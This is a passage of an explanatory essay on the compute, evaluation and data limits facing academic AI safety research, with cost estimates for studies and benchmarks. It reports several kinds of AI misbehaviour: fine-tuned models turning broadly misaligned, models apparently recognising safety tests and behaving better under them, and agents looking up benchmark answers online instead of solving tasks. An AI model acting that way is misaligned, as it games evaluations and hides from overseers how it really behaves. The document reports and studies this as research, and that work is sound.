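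## How much compute safety experiments need

AI safety researchers study how AI systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Their experiments can cost anywhere from less than a restaurant meal to hundreds of thousands of dollars, depending mostly on how much model training the researchers have to do themselves. Some experiments only require querying a commercial model or inspecting the internals of an open-weight one. Fine-tuning a model takes somewhat more compute, and large-scale reinforcement learning or pre-training a new model takes far more.

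### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a model fine-tuned only on insecure code also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. For example, it might endorse extremist politics or rule by AI. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what developers and users intend.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) investigated where such misbehaviour spreads. All six authors work at Carnegie Mellon University. They combined three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising) to make 12 training sets, each with 4,100 prompts and harmful answers. They fine-tuned an open-weight Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on one set at a time and tested it on all 12 combinations. A commercial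 model graded every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excluded gibberish.

The misbehaviour spread more easily to a new topic than to a new task. For example, a model that had learned to give bad medical advice was more likely to give bad financial advice than to write bad medical summaries. Further training on good answers from almost any of the 12 combinations restored normal behaviour.

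If each example is 500 word-pieces long and the model sees it three times, as in the Swahili project, one fine-tuning run takes about 20 minutes on one GPU. The repair experiment paired each of the 12 misaligned models with each of the 12 sets of good answers, for a total of 144 runs, or about 50 GPU-hours. A group with eight GPUs could finish these overnight. Real runs are slower, and the team also tested two other models, but a university could still easily run the experiment. However, the experiment depended on Google's commercial Gemini models, which wrote the 54,000 prompts and graded the answers.

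A model with emergent misalignment answers some questions much worse than others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on a question before the harmful fine-tuning helped to predict how badly it would answer afterwards. This prediction requires access to the model's internals.

### Reading unspoken words

A language model asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has can answer "eight" without first writing "spider". In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for unspoken intermediate words like "spider" inside Anthropic's Claude models.

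Each layer of a language model passes on a long list of numbers for every word-piece. Only the last layer's list translates directly into scores for the next word. To read the earlier layers, the Anthropic researchers built a tool that they call the Jacobian lens:

1. They run the model on ordinary text and calculate how a tiny change to each number in an earlier layer would change each number in the last layer, at the same word-piece and at all later ones. These effects form a table known as a Jacobian matrix.
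2. They average the tables over 1,000 texts to get one matrix, J, for each layer. Averaging removes effects that are peculiar to a single text.
3. They multiply the earlier layer's numbers, h, by J and convert the result into word scores just as the model does at its last layer.

In symbols,

- word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

where norm rescales the numbers, W is the model's own table for turning them into word scores, and softmax makes the scores add up to 1. The words at the top are those that h makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and treats the earlier layer as if it were the last.

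In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache discuss an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, who gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with "French". Claude then named the language as French and the country's old currency as the franc, but it continued the passage in Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model keeps a small set of concepts available for flexible reasoning, while routine processing goes on without them. The most interesting finding for safety is that words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the lens during tests for misbehaviour, which suggests that the model had recognised a test without saying so.

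Anthropic asked Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, to review the paper. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026), he and two trainees, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, reproduced the paper's core claims on an open-weight Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. They used 25 short texts instead of 1,000, and I estimate this took a few GPU-hours. For a model with 397 billion parameters, four texts took about an hour on eight GPUs. Nanda reports that a coding agent could do most of the work from the paper alone. He considers the lens good at suggesting explanations for a model's behaviour but less good at confirming them, and he expects many false positives.

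His team had an advance draft, but others followed quickly. Within days of the launch, Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens*, a public web page for exploring models with the method, covered ten more open-weight models. By October, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) at MIT and Cornell had worked out in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the lens tends to pick up internal directions along which a small disturbance grows strongly and coherently. Outsiders can't check what Anthropic found inside Claude, but they can apply the method to any model they can download.

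### Agents as safety researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used a commercial model to do the research in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They work at Anthropic, in its fellowship programme and at the University of California, Berkeley. They chose ten well-known failures, such as agreeing with a user's false belief or obeying a disguised harmful request. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open-weight model. Each attempt had about half an hour on one GPU, and the agents could continue for up to 48 hours.

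Chen and colleagues measured each failure with three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculated the share of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score that the method had closed, and then took the geometric mean of these shares. With two benchmarks, a method that closes 40 per cent of the gap on one and 10 per cent on the other scores 20 per cent. If a method closes none of the gap on one benchmark, its overall score is zero, so an agent can't succeed by improving on a single test.

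For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. On the seven failures for which experienced human researchers had proposed a method, the agents' best method beat the best human one. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a fair contest, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts.

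Each agent cost about $4 an hour in queries, so the search for one failure cost at most $960. The 150 training runs add about 75 GPU-hours, or $150 at Ai2's price of $2 per GPU-hour. The 28 human researchers received $150 an hour for up to eight hours, so their pay could have reached nearly $34,000, about three times the cost of the agents' work on all ten failures. As in the Swahili project, people's time was the most expensive part. If Narayanan is right that researchers will hand more of their experiments to AI, most universities will be able to afford that work at $4 an hour.

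The code is public, so an outside group could repeat the main experiment. It couldn't repeat the last one, because only Anthropic has the model used, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In that experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for the early version. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result was 65 per cent on an automated audit of all ten failures, against 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8.

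### Rewards and pre-training

Reinforcement learning takes more compute than ordinary fine-tuning because the model has to generate the text it learns from. Suppose a model with 32 billion parameters trains for 1,000 steps, and at each step it generates 16 answers to each of 64 problems, at 10,000 tokens per answer. Training on these 10 billion tokens takes about 1,400 GPU-hours. Generating them takes a third as much computation, but GPUs run far below their top speed when generating text. If they run at a tenth of the speed assumed for training, generation takes another 4,500 GPU-hours. The total is about 6,000 GPU-hours, or a month on eight GPUs. If each answer were a million-token agent transcript, the run would take 100 times as long.

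Safety researchers need such runs because some misbehaviour arises during reinforcement learning, when a model finds a way to earn the reward without doing the task. Askin and colleagues cite work on companies' production training in which filtering out episodes where a model had cheated did not remove the misalignment that followed. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their agents' fixes survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a developer would need to know before using them. They also warn that harder failures may appear only after an agent has been working for days, so observing them would take many long runs.

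Pre-training takes the most compute of any option, but some questions require it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether removing dangerous biology from the pre-training text would keep a model from learning it. The team came from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion word-pieces of either full or filtered text. The simpler filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious ones, about 8 per cent of the documents. To measure the effect safely, they used multiple-choice questions on harmless knowledge related to biological threats. The unfiltered model answered 53 per cent correctly, and the model trained with the simpler filter answered 40 per cent. On the questions that other models couldn't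 guess from the answer options alone, they scored 43 and 35 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Filtering did not reduce the models' general abilities.

People who download a model can try to restore the missing knowledge by training it further. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pre-training, usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training. The main result is that the filtered models resisted it for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

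Each model took 15,632 GPU-hours to train, or five days on 128 GPUs. The Swahili group's server would need 81 days to train one model and more than five months to train two for a comparison. One filtering run used less than 1 per cent as much calculation as training, but it occupied 80 GPUs for a day and a half. That is 2,880 GPU-hours, nearly a fifth of the training time, so counting only FLOP would understate the hardware the project needed. The team saved compute by training the models only until the unfiltered one could answer half the biology questions, since a filter's effect can't be measured on a model too weak to know the answers without it.

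The table compares the studies, using $2 per GPU-hour throughout, although some of them used newer chips that cost more.

| Resource | Example | Compute | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting an open-weight model | Nanda's lens for a model with 397 billion parameters | 8 GPU-hours (reported) | $16 (estimate) |
| Fine-tuning | Askin and colleagues' 144 repair runs | 50 GPU-hours (estimate) | $100 (estimate) |
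| Fine-tuning | Chen and colleagues' training runs for one failure | 75 GPU-hours (estimate) | $150 (estimate) |
| Queries to a commercial model | Chen and colleagues' agents for one failure | Up to 240 agent-hours (estimate) | Up to $960 (estimate) |
| Large-scale reinforcement learning | The hypothetical run described above | 6,000 GPU-hours (estimate) | $12,000 (estimate) |
| Pre-training | One of O'Brien and colleagues' models | 15,632 GPU-hours (reported) | $31,000 (estimate) |
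| Pre-training | All of O'Brien and colleagues' pre-training runs | Not stated as a total | $476,000 (reported contract) |

Almost any university group could afford the experiments in the first four rows. The others require a public machine or a partner, but not a company's largest cluster. A tenth of Isambard-AI could train one of O'Brien and colleagues' models in about 29 hours. Training that model took about 1/22,000 of the compute used to train Grok 4, according to the six-FLOP rule.

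### Results that change with model size

Experiments that need little compute mostly use small models, and some failures may appear only in the most capable ones. For example, only a model that can tell a test from real use can behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. Chen and colleagues note that some failures have no benchmark because they first appear in frontier models, or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one.

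Some findings hold across model sizes. Emergent misalignment has appeared consistently in different model families and at different scales, according to the studies that Askin and colleagues review. Chen and colleagues took the best method for each of ten failures and applied it to a model between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large, and it worked for all ten. But their original models had only 2 to 7 billion parameters, so even the larger ones were far smaller than frontier models. They ran new searches for models with 32 and 72 billion parameters and for the early version of Opus 4.8. This suggests that the search procedure works at large scale, but it doesn't show whether a method found on a small model would also work there.

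The evidence on the Jacobian lens is more mixed, because people have tried it on models of very different sizes. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* (2026), a self-described beginner with an ordinary Mac compared it with the older logit lens on two versions of GPT-2, with 124 and 355 million parameters. The logit lens was better at predicting the model's next word at every layer of the smaller version and at all but one layer of the larger. This is a single amateur test, and the logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2. But a student who had tried the Jacobian lens only on GPT-2 would probably have given up on it, as with the methods whose cost curves cross.

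*JLence*, one person's unreviewed replication on an Apple computer, covers models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The Jacobian lens was ahead of the logit lens at 7 billion parameters, but the logit lens did at least as well in the middle layers of the smallest model. Five of the six findings held up, but the separation between flexible reasoning and routine processing did not. When the replicator replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model named the wrong language, as Claude had, but unlike Claude it also switched to writing in French. The separation may develop only in larger models, though the replication's use of a simpler procedure than Anthropic's for some tests may also contribute to the difference.

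Another of these tests shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of size. Replacing "France" with "China" inside a model should change its answers about France but not those about Germany. The edit also changed the answers about Germany at 1.5 billion parameters, hardly affected them at 7 billion, but did change them at 9 billion. The first two models came from Alibaba and the third from Google, so the difference may come from how the developers trained them. Nanda's team also couldn't tell why its experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed at 27 billion parameters. He thinks the cause could be a weaker model or a mistake by his team.

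A failure found in a small model is therefore a good reason to look for it in larger ones, but its absence from a small model is weak evidence that larger ones lack it. Fixes need testing again at each scale because a larger model might, for instance, work out some of the biology that O'Brien and colleagues' filter removed. Testing at several sizes helps, as it does with efficiency, but someone still has to run the final test on the frontier model.

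### Compute set aside for safety

Some organisations provide compute for safety research. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, gives researchers free time on a cluster that began with about 256 A100s. The whole cluster could train one of the *Deep Ignorance* models in roughly a week, but many groups share it. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a grant programme with about £15 million in funding and an offer of up to £5 million in Amazon cloud credits. Those credits would pay for about a dozen pre-training projects like *Deep Ignorance*, or for thousands of fine-tuning studies.

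Demand for compute is probably growing quickly. Applications to MATS, the training programme that Blank and Bhatia attended, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI news site Transformer. The number of applicants is only a rough guide to this demand, since many will want to do research that needs few GPUs.

### An older argument about universities

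In the early 2020s, safety researchers argued on online forums about whether universities were a good place for their work. One participant worried about fields such as language processing, where nearly all the influential research seemed to come from industry. Safety proposals such as debate, in which two models argue and a human judges, were hard to test without a good language model. A professor's own research might then matter little, and most of their influence would come from students who left for companies. Another participant recommended working with industry or lobbying for government money, argued that toy problems were more useful than most people thought, and suggested that scaling laws could help researchers extrapolate from them.

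In a related debate, one writer argued that academia made a large, easily overlooked contribution to safety. Very few people worked on safety for its own sake, while thousands of academics worked on overlapping problems such as making models robust. Even if each academic contributed only a fifth as much as a dedicated safety researcher, the total could be substantial. Critics thought a fifth was too generous, because the central problems needed people who were deliberately trying to solve them. One guessed that the small safety community had done about 70 per cent of the work, weighted by value. The writer conceded that counting people was a crude measure and that industry would become more important.

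Transformer reports that companies and non-profits do a growing share of safety research because they have more resources and move faster than universities. David Krueger, a University of Montreal professor who took part in these debates, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on the best models. The article adds that some company employees have little more access than academics, which matches the accounts from Google.

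Academics now have less reason to worry about testing ideas without a good language model, because they can download one. The Carnegie Mellon team and the MIT and Cornell researchers who explained Anthropic's lens all did their experiments without a company co-author. Naomi Saphra, the lead author of *First Tragedy, then Parse*, told Transformer that safety had become a "super, super hot topic" and that universities had no shortage of students for it.

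## Evaluation as a limit on safety research

Even a safety group with plenty of students and GPUs has to find out whether its experiment worked. Chen and colleagues could set AI agents to work on ten kinds of failure only because researchers had already built several benchmarks for each. Saphra and colleagues argue that evaluation holds back language research in general. They recommend that academics work on it because they think it rewards careful thought, while extra hardware brings predictably diminishing returns. This advice helps a small group only if evaluation is a real bottleneck and the group has the resources to do the work.

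### How a metric shapes a system

Researchers use a metric to compare finished systems, but they also train systems to score well on it. In 2003 Franz Och published a way to adjust a translation program's settings to raise its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation. After that, flaws in BLEU could carry over into the programs tuned on it.

Suppose the human translation is "the minister did not resign on Friday evening". The machine translation "the minister did resign on Friday evening" reverses the meaning but gets a BLEU score of 52. "The minister stayed in office on Friday evening" is a fair translation but scores 0, because it shares no run of four words with the human version. Training a program on such scores pushes it towards the reversed translation.

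When translations were full of garbled word order, almost any metric could tell a bad system from a better one. Saphra and colleagues point out that the remaining errors become subtler as systems improve. Anyone can see that a garbled sentence is wrong, but a reader has to compare the translation with the original to notice a missing "not". In the Swahili project, a student could reject an ungrammatical answer at a glance, but a doctor would be needed to catch a fluent answer that recommends ten times the right dose.

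Researchers who can afford it therefore hire people to rate the output. Saphra and colleagues warn that people who give a single overall rating tend to reward fluency over accuracy, and that models trained on those ratings learn the same preference. An automatic metric can agree with experts' ratings better than untrained online workers do. In translation competitions, judges' choices sometimes produced no consistent ranking, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Some of the disagreement reflects real differences of opinion, which averaging the ratings hides.

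They recommend measuring what people can do with the output instead. Translation researchers have counted the corrections a professional has to make, or asked readers questions about a translated text. The Swahili group could test whether nurses who read the model's advice choose the right treatment, which would require recruiting nurses but little computing.

### Four measurements that failed in 2026

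The paper by Saphra and colleagues dates from the first year after ChatGPT's release. Several of the best-funded benchmarks of 2026 were also unsound, which suggests that evaluation is still a bottleneck.

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source Python software. The model gets a bug report and the code as it was before the fix, and hidden tests then check its solution. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Some tests required details that the bug report never mentioned. One imported a function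 by name, so a model failed if it fixed the bug but gave the function a different name.

That makes 82 flawed problems out of 500. The best model at the time was failing about 95, so there may have been much less room for improvement than its score suggested. OpenAI also found that its own models and those of two other companies could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark rather than repairing it, and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

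The Decoder, an AI news site, noted that OpenAI might have a strategic interest in retiring a benchmark whose contamination could make rivals look better. But OpenAI's next audit found problems in SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI itself had recommended. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the company estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and they put the number at 249. Nobody checked the other 445 tasks as closely, so the true figure may be higher. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and called for new benchmarks written by experienced developers.

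Models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, the best models must have passed some of them. One reason is that some tests accept incomplete fixes. Because the errors can raise or lower a score, a reader can't correct it by adding a fixed number of points.

These faults matter for safety because people use coding scores to judge how dangerous a model might be. OpenAI does so under its Preparedness Framework, which guides its decisions on releasing models. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had moved its public dashboard from Verified to Pro, partly to ground safety discussions, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

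FrontierMath had a different weakness, which was errors in the problems themselves. Expert mathematicians wrote and checked its several hundred problems, which typically take a specialist hours or days to solve. Each has a definite answer that a program can compare with the model's. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human review put the final figure at 42 per cent. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, which leaves 338. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) had announced the benchmark 19 months earlier, and throughout that time a model's correct answer could be marked wrong.

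The fourth failure had little to do with wrong answers. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, gives people and models the same software tasks. It times the people and fits a curve to the models' results. In simplified form,

- chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person needs, b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In May 2026 the organisation added a notice to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

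A test can show a model's limit only if the model fails often enough. The suite has 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. Suppose all 31 took exactly eight hours and b were 1. A model with a horizon of 16 hours would solve about 21 of them, and a model with a horizon of 32 hours about 25. Luck alone can easily change either number by two or three, so a doubling of the horizon could go unnoticed. METR's confidence interval for the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

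METR had anticipated this. In January it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which more than doubled the number of long tasks (METR, 2026). By February even the larger suite was nearly saturated (METR progress report, 2026). The analysis also became more fragile. In March METR (2026) explained that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20 per cent, with a smaller effect on earlier models.

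Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the field, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's suite lacks hard enough tasks only because METR asks for 50 per cent success, and that the same tasks are still hard enough at 80 or 95 per cent. He is right that reliability matters for real work, but measuring success at a higher threshold isn't easier. METR says that measuring a horizon at 99 per cent would require many more tasks, and that the result would depend more heavily on whether a few of them were broken.

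In November METR released an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Even so, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure.

Another problem with safety tests is that models can sometimes detect them. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its score overstates how safely it behaves in real use.

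All this supports the first part of the argument. Money had not prevented the errors, and some of them, such as the test that required a function name the task didn't mention, could have been avoided without any computing power. But the audits were expensive. OpenAI's two audits involved at least 2,258 reviews by engineers, which would cost about $170,000 if each review took half an hour and an engineer cost $150 an hour.

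### What it costs to run a benchmark

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the cost of running benchmarks over time by multiplying the amount of text each model processed and generated by its provider's price. It found that the cost of reaching a fixed score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025, while the cost of running the record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year.

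The best model can cost more to run even as computation gets cheaper, because newer models write far more text while they reason. If the price of computation falls by a factor of 10 but the next improvement needs 100 times as much computation, the new record-holder costs 10 times as much to run as the previous one. For a benchmark of hard science questions, Gundlach and colleagues associate about half of the measured progress with this extra spending.

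The estimates are rough. For science questions, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the yearly fall in prices runs from a factor of 2.4 to 11.5. For SWE-bench Verified, the interval is so wide that prices may not have fallen at all. The estimated rise at the frontier is based on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark.

Suppose a group pays $1,000 to test today's best model. At these rates, testing a model with the same score in two years would cost between $10 and $40. Testing the best model at that point would cost at least $9,000, and $324,000 at the upper rate. The upper figure is hard to believe as a forecast, but even the lower one exceeds a flat budget. For evaluation, as for training, the affordability wait can be short even while the spending ratio grows. Gundlach and colleagues say that rising costs can strain small academic groups, especially when a study needs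 several models or benchmarks, and that private firms have taken over some of this work.

Testing agents, which use tools and work through many steps, costs more than asking a model questions. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, making 21,730 attempts for about $40,000, or $1.84 each. The total is a fifth of the price of a server with eight A100s, so a well-funded university group can afford it, though perhaps not every few months.

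Much of the value came from reading the agents' logs. Some agents had looked up the benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task, and some had booked flights with the wrong credit card. Kapoor and colleagues had already paid for the runs when they also discovered that one of their agent programs had leaked answers to the model. They published all the logs, so other researchers can look for such behaviour without paying for new runs.

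Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the costs of a harder test, which consists of 68 unsolved problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has up to $300 and 72 hours for each problem, and it must write its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Running GPT-6 Astra once on all the problems cost roughly $20,000, and it solved two. Further attempts with larger budgets solved three more and brought the total cost to more than $220,000.

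The Lean requirement means that grading takes little human work. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) describes a related project, First Proof, in which 30 expert referees had to read 39 submissions in ordinary mathematical prose. Someone must repeat that work for every new system. But Lean also changes what the test measures, because a model may find a correct argument and fail to translate it. One proof by an OpenAI model took 18 pages in prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

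### How many trials a comparison needs

The number of attempts can matter as much as the price of each. Suppose a safety group wants to know whether a new training method changes how often an agent completes a task without breaking a rule, and the rate is near 50 per cent. The group wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points, at the usual 5 per cent level of significance. The number of independent trials for each model is

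- n = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where p is the success rate, d is the difference, 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 to the 80 per cent chance of detection. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.05, n is about 1,570. At $2 a trial, close to what Kapoor and colleagues paid, that is about $3,100 per model. To detect a difference half as large, the group would need four times as many trials. Conversely, a test with only 30 problems, such as the mathematics contest used in *s1*, can reliably detect a difference of about 36 points or more.

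Running the same task again doesn't provide a fully independent trial. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed ones, the correlation r between two runs of the same task is 2/3, and m runs of a task are worth

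- m / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent trials. Six runs are then worth only 1.4. If the whole suite behaved like this, METR's evaluation of about 1,000 runs would be worth some 230 independent trials, and a group that needed 1,570 would have to find more than 1,100 different tasks.

Having both models attempt the same tasks can recover some of the loss, because a hard task lowers both scores and largely drops out of the difference. In the ideal case, where exactly the same tasks are easy, hard and mixed for both models, about 520 runs each would be enough, at a cost of around $1,000 per model. The result would apply only to those tasks, and real models don't match so closely. METR (2026) says the error bars for comparisons between models are only "a bit smaller". Still, this is the kind of saving Saphra and colleagues have in mind, because it comes from thinking about the design.

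Rare failures take more trials to detect. If an agent does something dangerous once in 1,000 attempts, a group needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. At $2 each this is affordable, but at $300 it would cost $900,000.

The table applies the same arithmetic to longer tasks. The last row uses the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers.

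| Measurement | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A 5-point difference on short agent tasks | 1,570 trials at $2 | $3,100 per model |
| The same for nine models | 14,130 trials at $2 | $28,000 |
| A 5-point difference on tasks as long as the Erdős problems | 1,570 trials at $300 | $471,000 per model |
| Human completion times for 100 tasks of 40 hours | Two people per task at $150 an hour | $1.2 million |

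Human baselines are expensive because a person has to spend the full time on each task, and failed attempts give no usable completion time. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the others. Its original results showed the time horizon of AI models doubling about every four months in recent years, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, the tasks would have to become eight times as long every year to keep up. If the number of tasks stayed the same, the cost of human baselines would also grow eightfold a year, faster than the cost of frontier training runs.

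Human baselines are cheaper to collect in some subjects. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition* offered mathematicians $150 each for four and a half hours, plus $10,000 in prizes. Many people at universities might accept such an offer, but few would work on a task for a month on those terms.

### What academics can still lead

Statistics is the clearest opportunity. METR publishes its code and data, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed its 228 tasks with results from 26 AI systems. METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a person needs, but Fithian found that it hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

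In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less stable, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent. The post has not been peer reviewed, and AI wrote almost all of the code, but it shows that one person without a large budget can check one of the most influential charts in AI. The author could not run one check, which needs data on whether stronger people attempted the harder tasks, and has asked METR for the data.

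Academics are also well placed to study validity, or whether a test measures what people take it to measure. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are too artificial, and the sample of human testers too small and unrepresentative, to support the conclusions people draw. METR accepts part of this and has found that models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks it. Such criticism takes almost no resources, but finding out how misleading the scores are requires records of real work. For *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam had to rely on what OpenAI and Google chose to publish about their own use of AI. He concludes that the benchmarks greatly overstate the length of research tasks that models can handle.

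Writing good tasks takes expertise that universities have in almost every subject, and AI doesn't yet seem able to replace it. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Experts make mistakes too, as they did with FrontierMath, but AI is much better at finding those mistakes than at inventing the tasks. In OpenAI's second audit, agents supervised by a researcher found about four-fifths as many broken tasks as the engineers did. A university group could use agents for a first check and save its experts' time for the doubtful cases.

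Without a large budget, it is hard to run repeated trials of frontier agents on long tasks, collect human baselines that take weeks, or maintain rankings that have to include every new model. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate each model, partly because people have to check whether the model cheated, and it skips some models because it lacks capacity. A university group would find it difficult to sustain this work between grants.

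Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, and Epoch AI divided the work on the Erdős benchmark sensibly. Bloom chose the problems and checked the AI-written Lean versions, while Epoch AI paid for the runs. Bloom's part required years of familiarity with the subject but no GPUs. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. The benchmark will need new problems, because models trained after that date may have memorized the solutions.

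## Data and model access as limits on safety research

A group with a sound test and enough GPUs may still lack the data or model it needs to run the test. Saphra and colleagues argue that data limits many applications more than hardware does, mainly citing languages with little text. Google Translate at first worked only between Arabic and English, and more processors would not have enabled it to translate Haitian Creole. Researchers had to find or create parallel text. They used the proceedings of the European Parliament and of the legislature of Nunavut in northern Canada, translations of the Bible, and a Haitian Creole collection assembled quickly after the 2010 earthquake.

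Academics could collect such texts themselves. In safety research, much of the missing material already exists, but a company has it. A bigger budget for GPUs won't buy:

- records of how people really use AI systems
- the human feedback that companies train their models on
- training data and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training
- the weights of closed models, or versions of them without the usual restrictions

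### Records of real use

AI companies keep their users' conversations, and the best-known public substitute is WildChat. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built it by offering people free use of ChatGPT in return for permission to collect the transcripts, and gathered a million conversations in about a year. ChatGPT already had more than 100 million weekly users by then. If each of them started one conversation a week, the service would handle a million in less than two hours.

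The million conversations in this public collection are enough for most studies, but they are old and come from an unusual group of people. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) analysed 100,000 of them, which took place in 2023 and early 2024, mostly with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so it can't show how the models of 2026 fail. People who have agreed to share their transcripts are also less likely to discuss a bankruptcy or an illness. Other public collections have different gaps. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), LMSYS-Chat-1M covers 25 models but has less information about each conversation.

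*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot to study how people's use changed over time. Most outsiders lack such logs, and the researchers could not release theirs, so they repeated the analysis on a larger version of the public WildChat dataset. After cleaning, it had 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million internet addresses, or 1.4 per address. At least 60 per cent of the addresses must therefore appear only once. As with search engines' query logs, this makes it hard to follow one person's requests over time in the public data.

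*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure how much research there is on AI systems in use. It searched the titles and abstracts of 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities for high-risk topics such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4 per cent of the companies' papers and 6 per cent of the universities' papers matched. On behavioural problems such as flattery and persuasion, it counted 6 company papers and 16 university papers in just over five years.

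Strauss and colleagues want companies to share more data, but lack of access can't be the whole explanation, because companies have the logs and still published proportionally less on these topics than universities did. Strauss and colleagues attribute this to commercial incentives, since a company gains little by publicising the harm its product does. Their search also misses papers. For medicine, it looked for words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it could overlook the Swahili project.

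### Feedback and training data

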